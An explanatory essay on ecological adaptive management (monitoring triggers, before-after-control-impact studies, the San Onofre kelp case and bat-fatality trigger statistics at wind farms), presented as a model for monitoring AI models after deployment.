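# Adaptive management from ecology as a model for monitoring AI after deployment

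## What is adaptive management, and why consider it for AI?

Adaptive management is a method from ecology for managing a system under uncertainty. Managers act, monitor the results and adjust their actions by a procedure they planned in advance. Public agencies apply it to fisheries, forests, rivers and energy projects, where they often have to approve an activity before anyone can know all its effects. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they release a model to the public, and in the past few years several scholars of AI governance have proposed drawing on environmental agencies' experience with the method.

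### From prediction to monitoring

Much environmental law rests on prediction. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) set the pattern. *Adaptive Management and NEPA* (Glicksman and Page, 2022) explains that the Act was meant to force federal agencies to predict an action's harms, and consider ways to avoid them, before committing to it. An agency studies the proposal, publishes its forecast, adds measures to reduce the expected harm and goes ahead. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, called this sequence "predict, mitigate and implement".

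Under this model, the agency analyzes a project's effects only once. In 2003 the NEPA Task Force, in *Modernizing NEPA Implementation*, took up the Council's criticism that the resulting protection is only as good as the forecast. If the forecast is wrong or conditions change, the procedure doesn't require the agency to revisit the project. The Council favored a longer cycle: predict, mitigate, implement, monitor, and adapt, which means adjusting the project based on the monitoring results. The task force learned from interviews that few agencies collected long-term data on their projects' effects, and that agencies were generally reluctant to admit uncertainty about those effects.

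An agency using the longer cycle must still predict a project's effects. Some members of the public told the task force they feared agencies would approve projects on the promise of fixing them later. The task force answered that an agency must also analyze the possible adjustments and their side effects beforehand.

The idea predates the Council's formula. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set it out in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), a book that grew out of work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary for officials, explains that sudden changes in behavior are natural to many ecosystems and that people cannot predict many of them, so a long list of possible impacts drawn up at the start is bound to miss some. Managers then make matters worse by investing so heavily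 in their first plan that they cannot easily abandon it. Canadian foresters saved the timber industry by spraying against the spruce budworm, but years of spraying left the forest more vulnerable to new outbreaks. Fire prevention in North America and Europe let brush build up until the fires that did start burned hot enough to kill the big conifers, whose thick bark had protected them from ordinary fires. Holling's group wanted the design and budget to include monitoring and remedies from the first day.

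Carl Walters, who had worked with Holling since the late 1960s, pushed the argument further. The two had built dozens of computer simulations, on subjects from Pacific salmon to Austrian ski resorts, and repeatedly found important processes whose effects showed only over large areas or many years. One example is how the number of young fish changes with the number of spawning adults. Such processes are expensive to study by experiment, and scientists who need quick publications tend to avoid them. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), Walters concluded that management itself has to be the main experiment. He also saw a problem with the usual advice to proceed cautiously until the science improves, because a manager who never departs from a cautious policy never makes the observations that would show whether a bolder one works better.

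The cycle has several published versions. The law professors Ruhl and Fischman, in *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), reproduce one that a National Research Council committee drew up for the Klamath River basin, on the border of Oregon and California, where farmers, fishers and tribes had fought over water for decades. In slightly simplified words, its eight steps are:

1. Define the problem.
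2. Set goals and objectives for the ecosystem.
3. Determine the baseline, the measured condition before the action.
4. Build conceptual models of how the system works.
5. Select the actions to take.
6. Carry them out.
7. Monitor how the ecosystem responds.
8. Evaluate the results and propose remedies.

In step eight, managers evaluate the new state against the baseline. They then use the results to form new hypotheses, run new simulations and change their actions, which returns them to an earlier step.

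### Learning on purpose

*Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (Walters and Holling, 1990) distinguishes three approaches that might all be called adaptive. In trial and error, early choices are more or less haphazard, and managers later keep whatever gave better results. In passive adaptive management, they fit a single best model to the data they have, act as though it were correct, and refit it as new data arrive. In active adaptive management, they consider several rival models and choose actions partly to learn which model is right.

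A small calculation from the same article shows why the active form can pay. Suppose the managers of a salmon fishery have held the stock steady and believe its present size is the best one, while other analysts think a much larger stock would yield far more. Only letting the stock grow can settle the dispute, and that means smaller catches for some years. Walters and Holling give the present policy a long-term value of 1.0. Letting the stock grow is worth 0.5 if the managers were right all along and 2.0 if the other analysts were. With *p* as the probability that the managers are right, the expected value of the experiment is

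0.5*p* + 2.0(1 − *p*) = 2.0 − 1.5*p*,

which is greater than 1.0 whenever *p* is below two-thirds. Managers who are 60 percent sure of their own policy should therefore still run the experiment, at least if they care about the average outcome. Managers who look mainly at the worst outcome, 0.5, will refuse, and so will those who give little weight to harvests far in the future.

Passive management is cheaper and far more common, but Walters and Holling had two objections to it. First, it mixes up the effects of management with those of the environment. Even in fisheries with more than fifty years of records, scientists still argue over whether fishing or natural change caused a decline. Second, managers may never discover that their model is wrong if, under the current policy, it predicts the same results as the right one. Their example was the Florida Everglades, where wading birds had declined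 drastically. In 1985 managers adopted a plan to release water in a more natural pattern, on the theory that disrupted flows had caused nesting failures. But some of the birds might have moved north to the Carolinas, or the decline might have followed from the loss of feeding marshes at the edges, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either explanation was correct, the birds would not recover, and monitoring would not show why.

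Experiments of this kind are often too risky on a unique system. Walters and Holling found that the balance of risk and benefit changes drastically when managers have a collection of similar lakes or populations and can treat some differently.

### Triggers

A plan that promises only to "adjust as necessary" gives its managers wide discretion. Nie and Schultz's *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (2011), a report to a US Forest Service research station, describes agencies that embraced the flexibility of adaptive management but neglected the learning, a diluted practice that Ruhl and Fischman call "a/m-lite". One remedy is a trigger, which is a commitment made in advance to take a specified action if monitoring produces a specified result. Nie and Schultz draw on the legal scholar Holly Doremus, who saw such commitments as a way to settle the response before controversy starts.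 Triggers also give industry and conservationists some of the certainty that both want from a plan designed to change.

Nie and Schultz sort triggers by the colors of a traffic light. A red trigger marks a legal standard that the project may not cross. A yellow trigger shows that the project is harming a protected resource and calls for more mitigation, a different approach or a slower pace. A green trigger shows that conditions are good enough to go further. At the Pinedale Anticline gas field in Wyoming, a 15 percent fall in the mule deer population requires the Bureau of Land Management to choose from a list of responses, such as buying out leases or improving habitat. Montana's wolf plan uses a green trigger, allowing an annual hunt once the state has more than 20 breeding pairs. Red triggers alone come too late, because a species is often already in crisis by the time it crosses a legal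 limit. Deciding how far ahead of that limit to set a yellow trigger depends partly on science and partly on how much risk people will accept. Much of the controversy in the cases Nie and Schultz studied was about how much risk to accept.

A hypothetical wind farm shows how the parts work together. A company wants to build forty turbines on a ridge where a protected species of bat feeds. Its biologists record bat calls there for two summers before construction to establish a baseline. The regulator then issues an incidental take permit. "Take" means killing or harming protected animals, and this permit allows 50 bats a year. That limit is the red light, and the yellow light is set at 30. In the first year, searchers find 12 carcasses under the turbines. They miss most of the dead bats because scavengers carry some off and grass hides others. Trials with planted carcasses put the detection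 probability, *g*, at 0.3, so a rough estimate of the deaths is 12 / 0.3 = 40. This estimate is above the yellow light, although the raw count of 12 is not. The company must therefore begin the curtailment it agreed to, which means stopping the turbines on late-summer nights whenever the wind falls below a set speed.

The company in this example responds to the deaths without finding out why the bats die. Perhaps the turbines attract them, or perhaps the ridge lies on a migration route. To learn more, the company could curtail twenty turbines, leave the other twenty running and compare the two groups, but the permit does not require that. Nie and Schultz found the same pattern in eight American cases, covering endangered species, wildlife, oil and gas, forests and rangeland. They judged that "adaptive mitigation" or "contingency planning" described most of the cases better than experimental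 adaptive management did. Adaptive mitigation means responding to monitored harm with planned countermeasures, without experiments designed to learn the cause. The eight cases don't cover every trigger scheme, but they include several prominent ones from all four federal land agencies. Without such experiments, managers may apply one countermeasure after another and never address the cause. Not knowing the cause matters less when a countermeasure works regardless of it, as stopping the blades should.

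### Harms that appear only in use

Deploying an AI model means putting it into use outside the laboratory. The developer may run it on its own servers and give customers access over the internet (a hosted model), or publish the model's parameters so that others can run their own copies (an open-weight model). Deployment also includes the period after release. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, counts a system's continuous operation, monitoring and maintenance as part of its deployment. In the comparison with ecology, testing before release corresponds to the impact forecast, and deployment corresponds to the years when the turbines are running.

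Such testing has the same limits as the forecast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that deployment exposes systems to conditions that tests cannot fully reproduce. One of those conditions is scale. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the model, the fault occurs about 100 times a day.

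Users also do things that no tester thought of. Reuel and Undheim, in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), point out that new risks keep emerging as people use general-purpose models in more settings. Even a narrow system can behave differently from place to place. *Adaptive Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture and Food Systems* (2026) notes that models for irrigation or pest detection may perform differently across seasons, regions and crops, so problems often arise after deployment rather than at initial approval. Tests made of short exchanges also can't detect whether a person comes to rely on a chatbot over months of daily conversation.

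Other effects arise from the interaction between a model and society, so testing the model alone will miss them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes feedback loops in which predictions change what they predict. For example, algorithms that estimate house prices can influence what buyers pay, which then shapes the next estimates. The paper also warns of cascades. Many products rely on the same few models, so a minor defect in one model can spread to every product built on it.

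*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes monitoring after release much as an ecologist might, as a comparison of real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis. The evidence comes from records of where a model has been integrated and how much people use it, usage data from particular applications, and reports of incidents and impacts. Developers are already required by law, or have voluntarily committed, to do some of this monitoring. But a warning may leave the hazard in place unless it reaches someone with the power to intervene, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, and triggers are meant to make sure it does.

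### Proposals to borrow the method

Reuel and Undheim explicitly take "adaptive governance" from environmental governance. They want government committees that regularly hear outside experts, scheduled revisions of AI regulations, a faster way to adopt new requirements, and central registers of AI incidents. They let the choice of data, parameters and indicators depend on each country's circumstances. They come closest to proposing a trigger in a remark on the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. They suggest that the Act could have specified criteria that would force regulators to revisit that definition.

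Kolt and colleagues likewise urge policymakers to draw on adaptive management from climate policy and environmental governance. They observe that the main AI frameworks allow for revision but do not specify what information should prompt it. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before adding a system to its list of high-risk uses. They do not consider this a defect. They argue that rules that try to anticipate every contingency will fail, and that open-ended standards that give regulators discretion may on balance work better than prescriptive ones.

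That is a serious objection to fixed triggers, but it is in tension with another part of Kolt and colleagues' argument. They also want regulators to act early, on incomplete evidence, because the harm from delay can multiply while the burden of extra safeguards only adds up. Nie and Schultz's account of how agencies have tended to use open-ended discretion includes little early action. Triggers also don't have to anticipate everything. They can cover a few harms that someone knows how to measure and leave the rest to judgment. Kolt and colleagues leave the thresholds for particular settings to future work.

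More recent proposals add some detail. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) sets out a protocol with continuous monitoring, explicit criteria for updating beliefs and automatic triggers for reassessment, though it draws these from the study of complex systems, not ecology. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) proposes that governments treat AI policies as hypotheses to test and revise. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), published in September, recommends adaptive regulation with periodic review as the default for emerging technologies, and warns that companies may find ways around rules.

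Nearly all of these proposals would adapt the regulations, whereas a wind-farm trigger changes how one company runs its turbines and leaves the law as it is. The AI counterpart would act on one deployed model. The closest proposal here is the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a piece of technical guidance that advises developers to identify "trigger events" by asking, for example, what they would do if monitoring indicated that one of their safeguards was not working as expected. A developer could answer in general terms, or could pre-register a trigger by naming an indicator, a threshold, a statistical test and an action, and lodging all four with a third party before release.

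## How do ecologists show that a project caused the harm?

If bats decline after a wind farm opens on a ridge, the cause may be the turbines, a cold spring or a disease. Comparing the ridge before and after construction can't separate these causes. Comparing it with another ridge only after construction can also mislead, because the two ridges may always have had different numbers of bats. Ecologists therefore combine the two comparisons in the before-after-control-impact (BACI) design. "Impact" means the project site, and "control" means a reference site, which is similar but not affected by the project.

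### The double comparison

The basic design has four steps:

1. Choose a reference site close enough to share the project's weather but beyond the reach of its effects.
2. Before construction, measure the same thing in the same way at both sites.
3. Keep measuring at both sites after the project starts.
4. Subtract the change at the reference site from the change at the project site.

With *I* for the impact site and *C* for the control, the estimated effect is

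(*I*<sub>after</sub> − *I*<sub>before</sub>) − (*C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>).

At the hypothetical farm of forty turbines, detectors on the ridge record an average of 60 bat calls a night before construction and 36 after. On a reference ridge with no turbines, the average falls from 50 to 32. The estimated effect of the farm is (36 − 60) − (32 − 50) = −24 + 18 = −6 calls a night. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 24 lost calls to the farm, although 18 of them match the decline on the reference ridge.

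The estimate also depends on whether ecologists compare declines as numbers of calls or as proportions. Subtraction assumes that without the turbines the project ridge would also have lost 18 calls, falling from 60 to 42, so the turbines reduced its calls by 14 percent. But a disease usually kills a fraction of a population. The reference ridge kept 64 percent of its calls, and 64 percent of 60 is about 38, so by this method the turbines reduced calls by only 6 percent. Ecologists therefore often use logarithms, which turn ratios into differences.

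BACI can also reveal harm that a simple comparison misses. *Final Report of the Marine Review Committee to the California Coastal Commission* (Murdoch, Fay and Mechalas, 1989) gives an example from the San Onofre nuclear plant in southern California. In 1982 the kelp bed beside the plant covered roughly 150 hectares, and a reference bed covered roughly 50. By February 1988 the bed beside the plant was about the same size as before, but the reference bed had tripled in what were excellent years for kelp. The formula gives (150 − 150) − (150 − 50) = −100 hectares. Counting only the denser kelp, and correcting for extra rock at the reference bed, the committee put the loss at 80 hectares.

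### Why one reference site is weak evidence

BACI assumes that without the project, the difference between the two sites would have stayed about the same. If there is only one reference site, a local accident there can make this assumption false. The Barn kelp bed, 11 kilometers south of San Onofre, disappeared in 1980, probably because sand buried it after severe coastal erosion, and had returned by early 1987. If Barn had been the only reference site, a baseline from 1979 would have hidden the plant's damage because Barn collapsed too, while a baseline from 1982 would have exaggerated it because Barn later recovered.

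Another flaw in early BACI studies was that biologists might survey each site only once before the project and once after, taking many samples each time. The samples could show that the two sites had diverged between those dates, but natural populations do that constantly. Treating repeated samples of one event as independent evidence is called pseudoreplication. In *Environmental Impact Assessment: "Pseudoreplication" in Time?* (1986), the statistician Allan Stewart-Oaten, with William Murdoch and Keith Parker, proposed surveying both sites at nearly the same time, on many dates before and after the project starts. Each date then supplies one difference between the sites, and biologists test whether the average difference changed. At San Onofre, they netted fish at both sites on the same nights, about 60 times before the new reactors started and about 30 times after.

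In the early 1990s, in a series of articles on going "beyond BACI", the Australian ecologist A. J. Underwood objected to relying on a single reference site, however many times it was sampled, because any two places can diverge for years. He recommended using several reference sites and testing whether the change at the project site was large compared with the variation among them. Suppose four reference ridges lost 10, 15, 20 and 27 calls a night. The wind farm's loss of 24 would be within their range. If all four had lost between 17 and 19, the same loss would be unusual, although the average reference loss is 18 in both cases. Underwood also warned that a disturbance can make a population fluctuate more without changing its average, and that a test of averages will miss this.

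### How a large decline can escape notice

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It rises with the size of the effect and the number of surveys, and falls as the measurements get noisier. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the difference between the two sites from one survey to the next. With *n*<sub>b</sub> independent surveys before and *n*<sub>a</sub> after, the standard error of the estimated change is

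*s* × √(1/*n*<sub>b</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>a</sub>).

Suppose *s* is 0.8 on a logarithmic scale and the project halves the population, a change of −0.69 on that scale. With eight surveys before and eight after, the standard error is 0.4. A result is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than one time in 20. Here, the estimated change would have to be at least about 0.86 in size, so a real halving of the population will usually not produce a significant result.

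| Surveys before | Surveys after | Chance of detecting a 50% decline | Chance of detecting a 20% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | about 36% | about 8% |
| 32 | 32 | about 93% | about 20% |
| 8 | unlimited | about 69% | about 12% |

The last row shows that a short baseline limits what any later monitoring can detect. Biologists can extend the monitoring after a project opens, but they can't go back for more baseline surveys. These figures also assume that the surveys measure abundance without bias. Detection probability is a separate problem, because some animals die unseen.

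Murdoch and colleagues ran into these limits. To halve the smallest change they could detect, they needed four times as many samples. Fish living in the open water of the kelp bed appeared to have declined by 17 percent in number and 33 percent in weight, but neither result was statistically significant, which is poor evidence that the fish were safe. Looking at many species together partly solved the problem. If the plant had no effect, increases and decreases should be about equally common, so declines across most species would be suspicious even if no single species showed a significant change.

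Ecologists can also accept more false alarms. In the example with eight surveys on each side, raising the accepted false alarm rate from one in 20 to one in 10 increases the chance of detecting a halving from 36 to about 50 percent. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledged that no level is correct. They kept to one in 20 and labeled results between the two levels "almost significant".

### The San Onofre study

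In 1973 California's coastal commission refused Southern California Edison a permit to add two reactors at San Onofre. It granted the permit the next year, before anyone had fully analyzed the harm to marine life (California Coastal Commission, *Adopted Findings and Conditions*, 1997). The permit set up a Marine Review Committee of three scientists to predict the plant's effects and later measure them. The commission, Edison, and the environmental groups opposing the project each appointed one member. The commission kept the power to order changes to the cooling system, even cooling towers, if the committee found substantial harm.

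The new reactors drew in about 2.4 billion gallons of seawater a day and returned the warmed water offshore through long pipes. At the permit hearings, experts had warned that the plant would kill or carry away so much plankton that a "desert" would form along the coast, so the committee sampled plankton as well as fish, kelp and seabed animals. Contractors collected the data, the committee's analysts repeated the contractors' calculations, and 99 outside scientists advised the committee or reviewed its work. In 1979 the commission asked the committee to fit new research on remedies into its projected 1980 spending of $3.2 million, which was already about a third below the previous year's rate.

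The desert never appeared, because the discharged water mixed with the sea much faster than the witnesses had assumed. The worst local damage was in the kelp bed. Murdoch and colleagues estimated that the power plant had reduced the area of moderate to dense kelp by 60 percent, or 80 hectares, though the true loss could have been from 40 to 100 hectares. Fish near the bottom of the bed were down about 70 percent, or 28 tons. Thirteen species of snail and a sea urchin had declined by 30 to 90 percent. The intakes also killed at least 21 tons of fish a year, along with billions of eggs and larvae. The committee used simple models to infer from these deaths that some fish stocks across the Southern California Bight were probably 1 to 10 percent smaller, its only finding of harm that was not based on measured declines.

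The committee's forecasts, published in 1980 after several years of study, had a mixed record. It correctly predicted that cloudy water from the plant would shrink the kelp bed by suppressing young kelp. But it also predicted that some mysids, which are small shrimp-like animals, would decline and that bottom-dwelling fish would not increase, and both increased. The permit had stated that keeping the discharge pipes 1,900 feet from the kelp would prevent substantial harm.

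The committee had only one usable reference bed for kelp, at San Mateo, 4.5 kilometers north of the plant, so it also looked for the mechanism by which the plant could harm kelp. In April 1986 biologists found 1,682 microscopic kelp in their sexual stage per 100 square centimeters in the northern part of the San Onofre bed, and 402 at San Mateo. A month later San Mateo had 32 of the next stage and the northern part of San Onofre had none. The kelp was reaching the San Onofre bed but failing to develop there. When biologists moved stones carrying young kelp from San Mateo to San Onofre, fewer than half as many survived as on stones they put back at San Mateo. One reactor stopped pumping in January and February 1987, and kelp recovered in the inshore part of the bed, near that reactor's discharge. The biologists calculated from the size of the new kelp that it had passed through the vulnerable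 stage that January.

Fay, the environmental groups' appointee, thought the committee had understated several effects. Mechalas, Edison's appointee, supported the findings, which made it harder for the company to dispute the harm.

### The reef and the wetland

Cooling towers would have cut the water flow by at least 90 percent, but the committee estimated that they would cost $1 billion to build and up to another $1 billion in lost efficiency. Fay was the only one of the three members to recommend them. In 1991 the commission chose compensation instead. It required Edison to restore 150 acres of wetland, install devices to keep fish out of the plant, build a 300-acre kelp reef and pay for independent monitoring. Fay told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the commission had chosen a "cosmetic solution". According to the newspaper, the two commissioners who voted against the plan seemed worried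 that the remedies were unproven.

Edison later asked the California Coastal Commission to reduce its obligations. In 1997 the commission rejected most of the requests but accepted a lower estimate of the kelp loss, 179 acres. The reef then had to support 150 acres of kelp and 28 tons of fish, and Edison had to help fund a fish hatchery. Workers finished dredging a channel from the wetland to the sea in 2011, and scientists have monitored the wetland every year since 2012, according to UC Santa Barbara (2025).

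Edison tested designs on a small experimental reef from 1999 and finished the main reef in 2008, bringing the total to 175 acres. This was too small, and the California State Lands Commission (2019) noted that the reef had missed the fish standard every year from 2009 to 2016 and had earned no credit. Edison added 198 acres in 2019 and 2020, more than seven years after the reactors were shut down.

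*Annual Report of the Status of Condition C* (Reed, Beheshti and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of performance standard. Absolute standards set fixed amounts. At least 90 percent of the original hard surface must remain available to marine life, and the reef must supply 150 acres of kelp and 28 tons of fish for each of the 32 years that the commission counts as the plant's operating life. An area counts toward the 150 acres only if it has more than four adult kelp per 100 square meters. Relative standards compare the reef with two natural reefs, San Mateo and Barn, on 11 measures such as the number of fish species and the cover of algae. To earn a year's credit, the reef must pass at least as many of these measures as the natural reef that passes fewer, keep its hard surface, and show no serious damage from invasive or undesirable species.

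Full monitoring uses an unusual test for the relative standards. The reef fails a measure if the *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large, is no greater than the shortfall. A 30 percent shortfall fails if *p* is 0.30 or less, while a 5 percent shortfall fails only if *p* is 0.05 or less. This makes it harder for a badly performing reef to pass just because the data are noisy. Since 2024 the scientists have sampled less and simply compared averages.

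In 2025 the reef passed eight of the 11 measures and each natural reef passed seven. The reef's totals since 2019, when credit began, were:

| Standard | Earned in 2025 | Total so far | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual standards | 1 year | 7 years | 32 years |
| Kelp | 32 acres | 308 acres | 4,800 acres |
| Fish | 33 tons | 193 tons | 896 tons |

At the average rate so far, the fish requirement would take about 25 more years and the kelp requirement about a century. But kelp has also declined at the natural reefs, and divers have recorded no adult kelp at San Mateo since 2022. Reed and colleagues attribute the decline to regional conditions, not a fault in the artificial reef. The relative standards allow for such a decline, but the kelp standard does not, so Edison must wait for credit until the kelp returns. Huckelbridge, Teufel and Pausch (2024), in *Executive Director’s Determination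 to Transition to Reduced Monitoring*, nevertheless judged the reef successful after three good years. That judgment makes sense for the annual standards, but the reef has supplied only 6 percent of the required kelp.

### What had to be settled before construction

The baseline at San Onofre was nearly too short. The committee abandoned a study of small animals that grow on boulders because there was too little data from before the new reactors started. It began its best sonar surveys of kelp in 1982, when the reactors were already pumping about half their later volume of water, so it could not use those surveys for a formal BACI test. The reference sites also had to be in place before the reactors started. Similarly, an AI developer would have to plan a comparison group before release, because releasing a model to everyone at once would leave no unexposed group for comparison.

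The committee left some choices about the analysis until later. Murdoch and colleagues explain that several mathematical transformations of the data were often suitable, and that they reported only one, usually whichever gave the most significant result. This makes false alarms more likely than the stated one in 20. The kelp finding has enough independent support to remain credible, but a marginal finding might not. Choosing the transformation in advance would have removed the doubt.

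The permit also never defined how much harm counted as "substantial". In August 1979 the commission's staff proposed requiring Edison to extend the discharge pipes if the committee found that the plant was destroying 25 percent of the kelp bed. The staff dropped the proposal that November, partly because extending the pipes would be difficult once the reactors were running. Ten years later the committee reported a loss of 60 percent. By then, moving the discharge would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the committee advised against it.

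## How is a trigger threshold set when most harm goes unseen?

Unlike the San Onofre permit, an incidental take permit for a wind farm can set a numeric limit on harm, such as 60 bat deaths in 30 years. But most bat deaths go unseen, so the company and the regulator can only estimate whether the farm has passed its limit. They have to agree on how many deaths to allow and how strong the evidence of excess deaths must be before the company has to act.

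### From carcasses to deaths

Searchers walk the ground under the turbines at regular intervals and record the carcasses they find. They miss carcasses that scavengers take, that grass hides, or that land outside the searched area. *Acoustic exposure reveals variation in curtailment effectiveness at reducing bat fatality*, by Peterson, Rusk and colleagues, describes searches at two Missouri wind farms with 69 turbines each. Every two or three days, searchers walked lines six meters apart and scanned three meters to each side. In 2021, only 24 turbines at each farm had cleared plots, with plants mowed to about 13 centimeters. At the other 45, searchers covered only the turbine pads and access roads.

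To find the detection probability *g*, ecologists estimate each kind of loss separately:

1. **Area:** they work out what share of the carcasses should land on searched ground.
2. **Persistence:** they lay out carcasses and return over the following days to see how long each one lasts.
3. **Searcher efficiency:** they plant carcasses without telling the searchers where, and count how many the searchers find.

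Suppose half the carcasses land on searched ground, 80 percent of those last until the next search, and searchers find 30 of 40 planted carcasses, or 75 percent. Then *g* = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3. Real calculations are more complicated because searchers may find a carcass they missed on an earlier visit, and older carcasses can be harder to spot.

With *X* carcasses found, the basic estimate of the number of deaths is

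*M* = *X* / *g*.

At the hypothetical farm of forty turbines, 12 carcasses and a *g* of 0.3 gave an estimate of 40 deaths. Chance affects this estimate even if *g* is exactly right. If 40 bats died and searchers had a 30 percent chance of finding each one, they would usually find between 6 and 18, so the estimate could fall anywhere from 20 to 60. That range includes both the farm's yellow light of 30 and its limit of 50.

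At many wind farms, the probability of finding a carcass (*g*) is below 0.3. Dalthorp and Huso (2015), in *A Framework for Decision Points to Trigger Adaptive Management Actions*, a US Geological Survey report, put *g* near 0.3 for intensive bat searches in the Midwest and at 0.1 or less for searches of roads and pads. It can reach 0.8 in extensive searches for eagles, whose carcasses are larger and last longer on the ground. Companies can raise *g* by searching more turbines, searching more often, clearing vegetation or using trained dogs, all of which cost money.

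The basic formula is no help when searchers find nothing, because 0 / *g* is zero whatever the value of *g*. The chance of missing all of *M* carcasses is (1 − *g*)<sup>*M*</sup>. In Dalthorp and Huso's example, 150 animals die and *g* is 0.01. The chance of finding none is 0.99<sup>150</sup>, or 22 percent, so an empty search says almost nothing about whether the farm is safe. With a *g* of 0.75, searchers would miss all of three carcasses only 1.6 percent of the time, and finding nothing would be strong evidence that no more than one or two animals had died. The same formula gives the largest number of deaths that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of finding nothing:

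| Detection probability | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 298 |
| 0.08 | 35 |
| 0.30 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2 |

### Three triggers

Because of this uncertainty, Dalthorp and Huso work with a range of possible totals. They start with a prior, which weights the possible totals before any data come in, and use Bayes' theorem to update it with the carcass count and *g*. From the result they calculate *M*\*, a number chosen so that the true total has a probability of 1 − α of being at or below it. If α is 0.5, *M*\* is a middle estimate, about as likely to be too low as too high. If α is 0.1, it is a cautious upper bound, with a 10 percent chance that more animals have died.

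The **cumulative trigger** fires when *M*\* exceeds the number of deaths the permit allows over its lifetime. The company must then prevent further deaths. Dalthorp and Huso simulated a farm with a 30-year permit for 60 deaths, where an average of two animals died each year. They set *g* at 0.3 for the first three years and 0.08 after that. In this run, the true number of deaths passed 60 in year 25.

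| α | Year the trigger fired | True deaths by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | more than 60 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 |

The choice of α moved the date by 16 years for the same farm and carcasses. The early dates are partly due to bad luck, since the expected total at this death rate is 20 deaths by year 10, not 30. They also rest on very few carcasses. If two animals died every year, searchers would expect to find about six over 30 years (3 × 2 × 0.3 + 27 × 2 × 0.08). From year four on, each carcass found represents about 12 deaths.

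Dalthorp and Huso see a case for the middle estimate. A permitted total is often the number of deaths that the regulator expects and the company has agreed to offset, and a somewhat higher number would not put the species in immediate danger. With the middle estimate, some farms will exceed their totals unnoticed, but the average across many farms should stay close to the permitted level. This argument is much weaker for a species that could not survive the excess at even one farm.

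A limit on the total also allows for ordinary variation between years. A farm whose long-run average matches the permitted average will exceed it in about half of all years, so a strict annual limit would penalize the farm for chance variation. But a farm could use up its 30-year allowance in five years, and a cumulative trigger with α at 0.5 would usually fire only after that.

The **rate trigger** is meant to catch such a farm sooner. Each year, the company tests the carcass count from the latest three years against the permitted annual rate. The trigger fires if the probability that the true rate is within the permitted one falls below a second chosen level, α′. Dalthorp and Huso work through a case with two permitted deaths a year, a *g* of 0.3 and an α′ of 0.01. Five carcasses in three years do not fire the trigger, although the estimated death toll is about 17 (5 / 0.3) and the permit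 allows six. Six carcasses do fire it. A farm that killed two animals a year would produce an average of 1.8 findable carcasses in three years, and six or more about 1 percent of the time.

The exact calculation depends on the prior. After *X* carcasses in three years, the possible annual rates follow a gamma distribution with rate parameter 3*g*, here 0.9. The shape parameter is *X* + 1 with a flat prior, which gives every rate equal weight, and *X* + ½ with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to low rates. The trigger fires if the 1st percentile of this distribution is above two deaths a year. Dalthorp and Huso say they use the Jeffreys prior, but the lower bounds they report, 1.98 for five carcasses and 2.59 for six, match the flat prior. The Jeffreys prior gives about 1.70 and 2.28. With either prior, six carcasses fire the trigger and five do not, though five come very close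 with the flat prior.

With α′ at 0.05, the trigger would fire at four carcasses under the flat prior and at five under the Jeffreys prior. Anyone who fixes a trigger in advance, for a wind farm or an AI model, therefore needs to specify the prior as well as the threshold.

The **reversion trigger** sets the evidence needed to lift a restriction. Suppose curtailment halves deaths and the permit allows two a year. Lifting the curtailment would double the current rate, so the company must first show that the current rate is below one a year. Dalthorp and Huso require the probability of this to exceed 1 − α<sub>r</sub>, where α<sub>r</sub> is a third level the parties choose.

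Even a farm where searchers never find a carcass can wait a long time to meet this test. If the company must be 90 percent sure, the wait under the Jeffreys prior is five years at a *g* of 0.3 and 17 years at 0.08. If it only has to be 50 percent sure, one year without finding a carcass is enough at a *g* of 0.3. But a farm that kills two animals a year under curtailment, and should stay curtailed, has a 55 percent chance of such a year. In Dalthorp and Huso's simulations with α<sub>r</sub> at 0.5, a sizable fraction of farms also lifted restrictions they still needed, especially where the permit allowed fewer than two deaths a year.

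### False alarms and missed harm

A trigger can fire at a farm that is within its limit, or fail to fire at one that is not. For a given amount of monitoring, reducing one error increases the other. The rate trigger with an α′ of 0.01 guards mainly against false alarms. The following chances are for a single three-year period at a farm with two permitted deaths a year:

| Detection probability | Carcasses needed to fire | Farm kills 2 a year | Farm kills 4 a year | Farm kills 6 a year |
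|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 6 | 1% | 16% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 11 | 1% | 37% | 85% |

At a *g* of 0.3, a farm killing three times its permitted number is more likely than not to finish the period without firing the trigger. Repeating the test each year gives more chances to catch such a farm, but also more chances of a false alarm. In Dalthorp and Huso's simulations with a *g* of 0.08 after the third year, about 12 percent of farms at the permitted rate fired the trigger exactly once in 30 years, and so did about 12 percent of farms 50 percent above that rate. A single firing therefore couldn't distinguish the two groups, and Dalthorp and Huso suggest that two firings may be needed. Farms at three times the permitted rate fired the trigger often.

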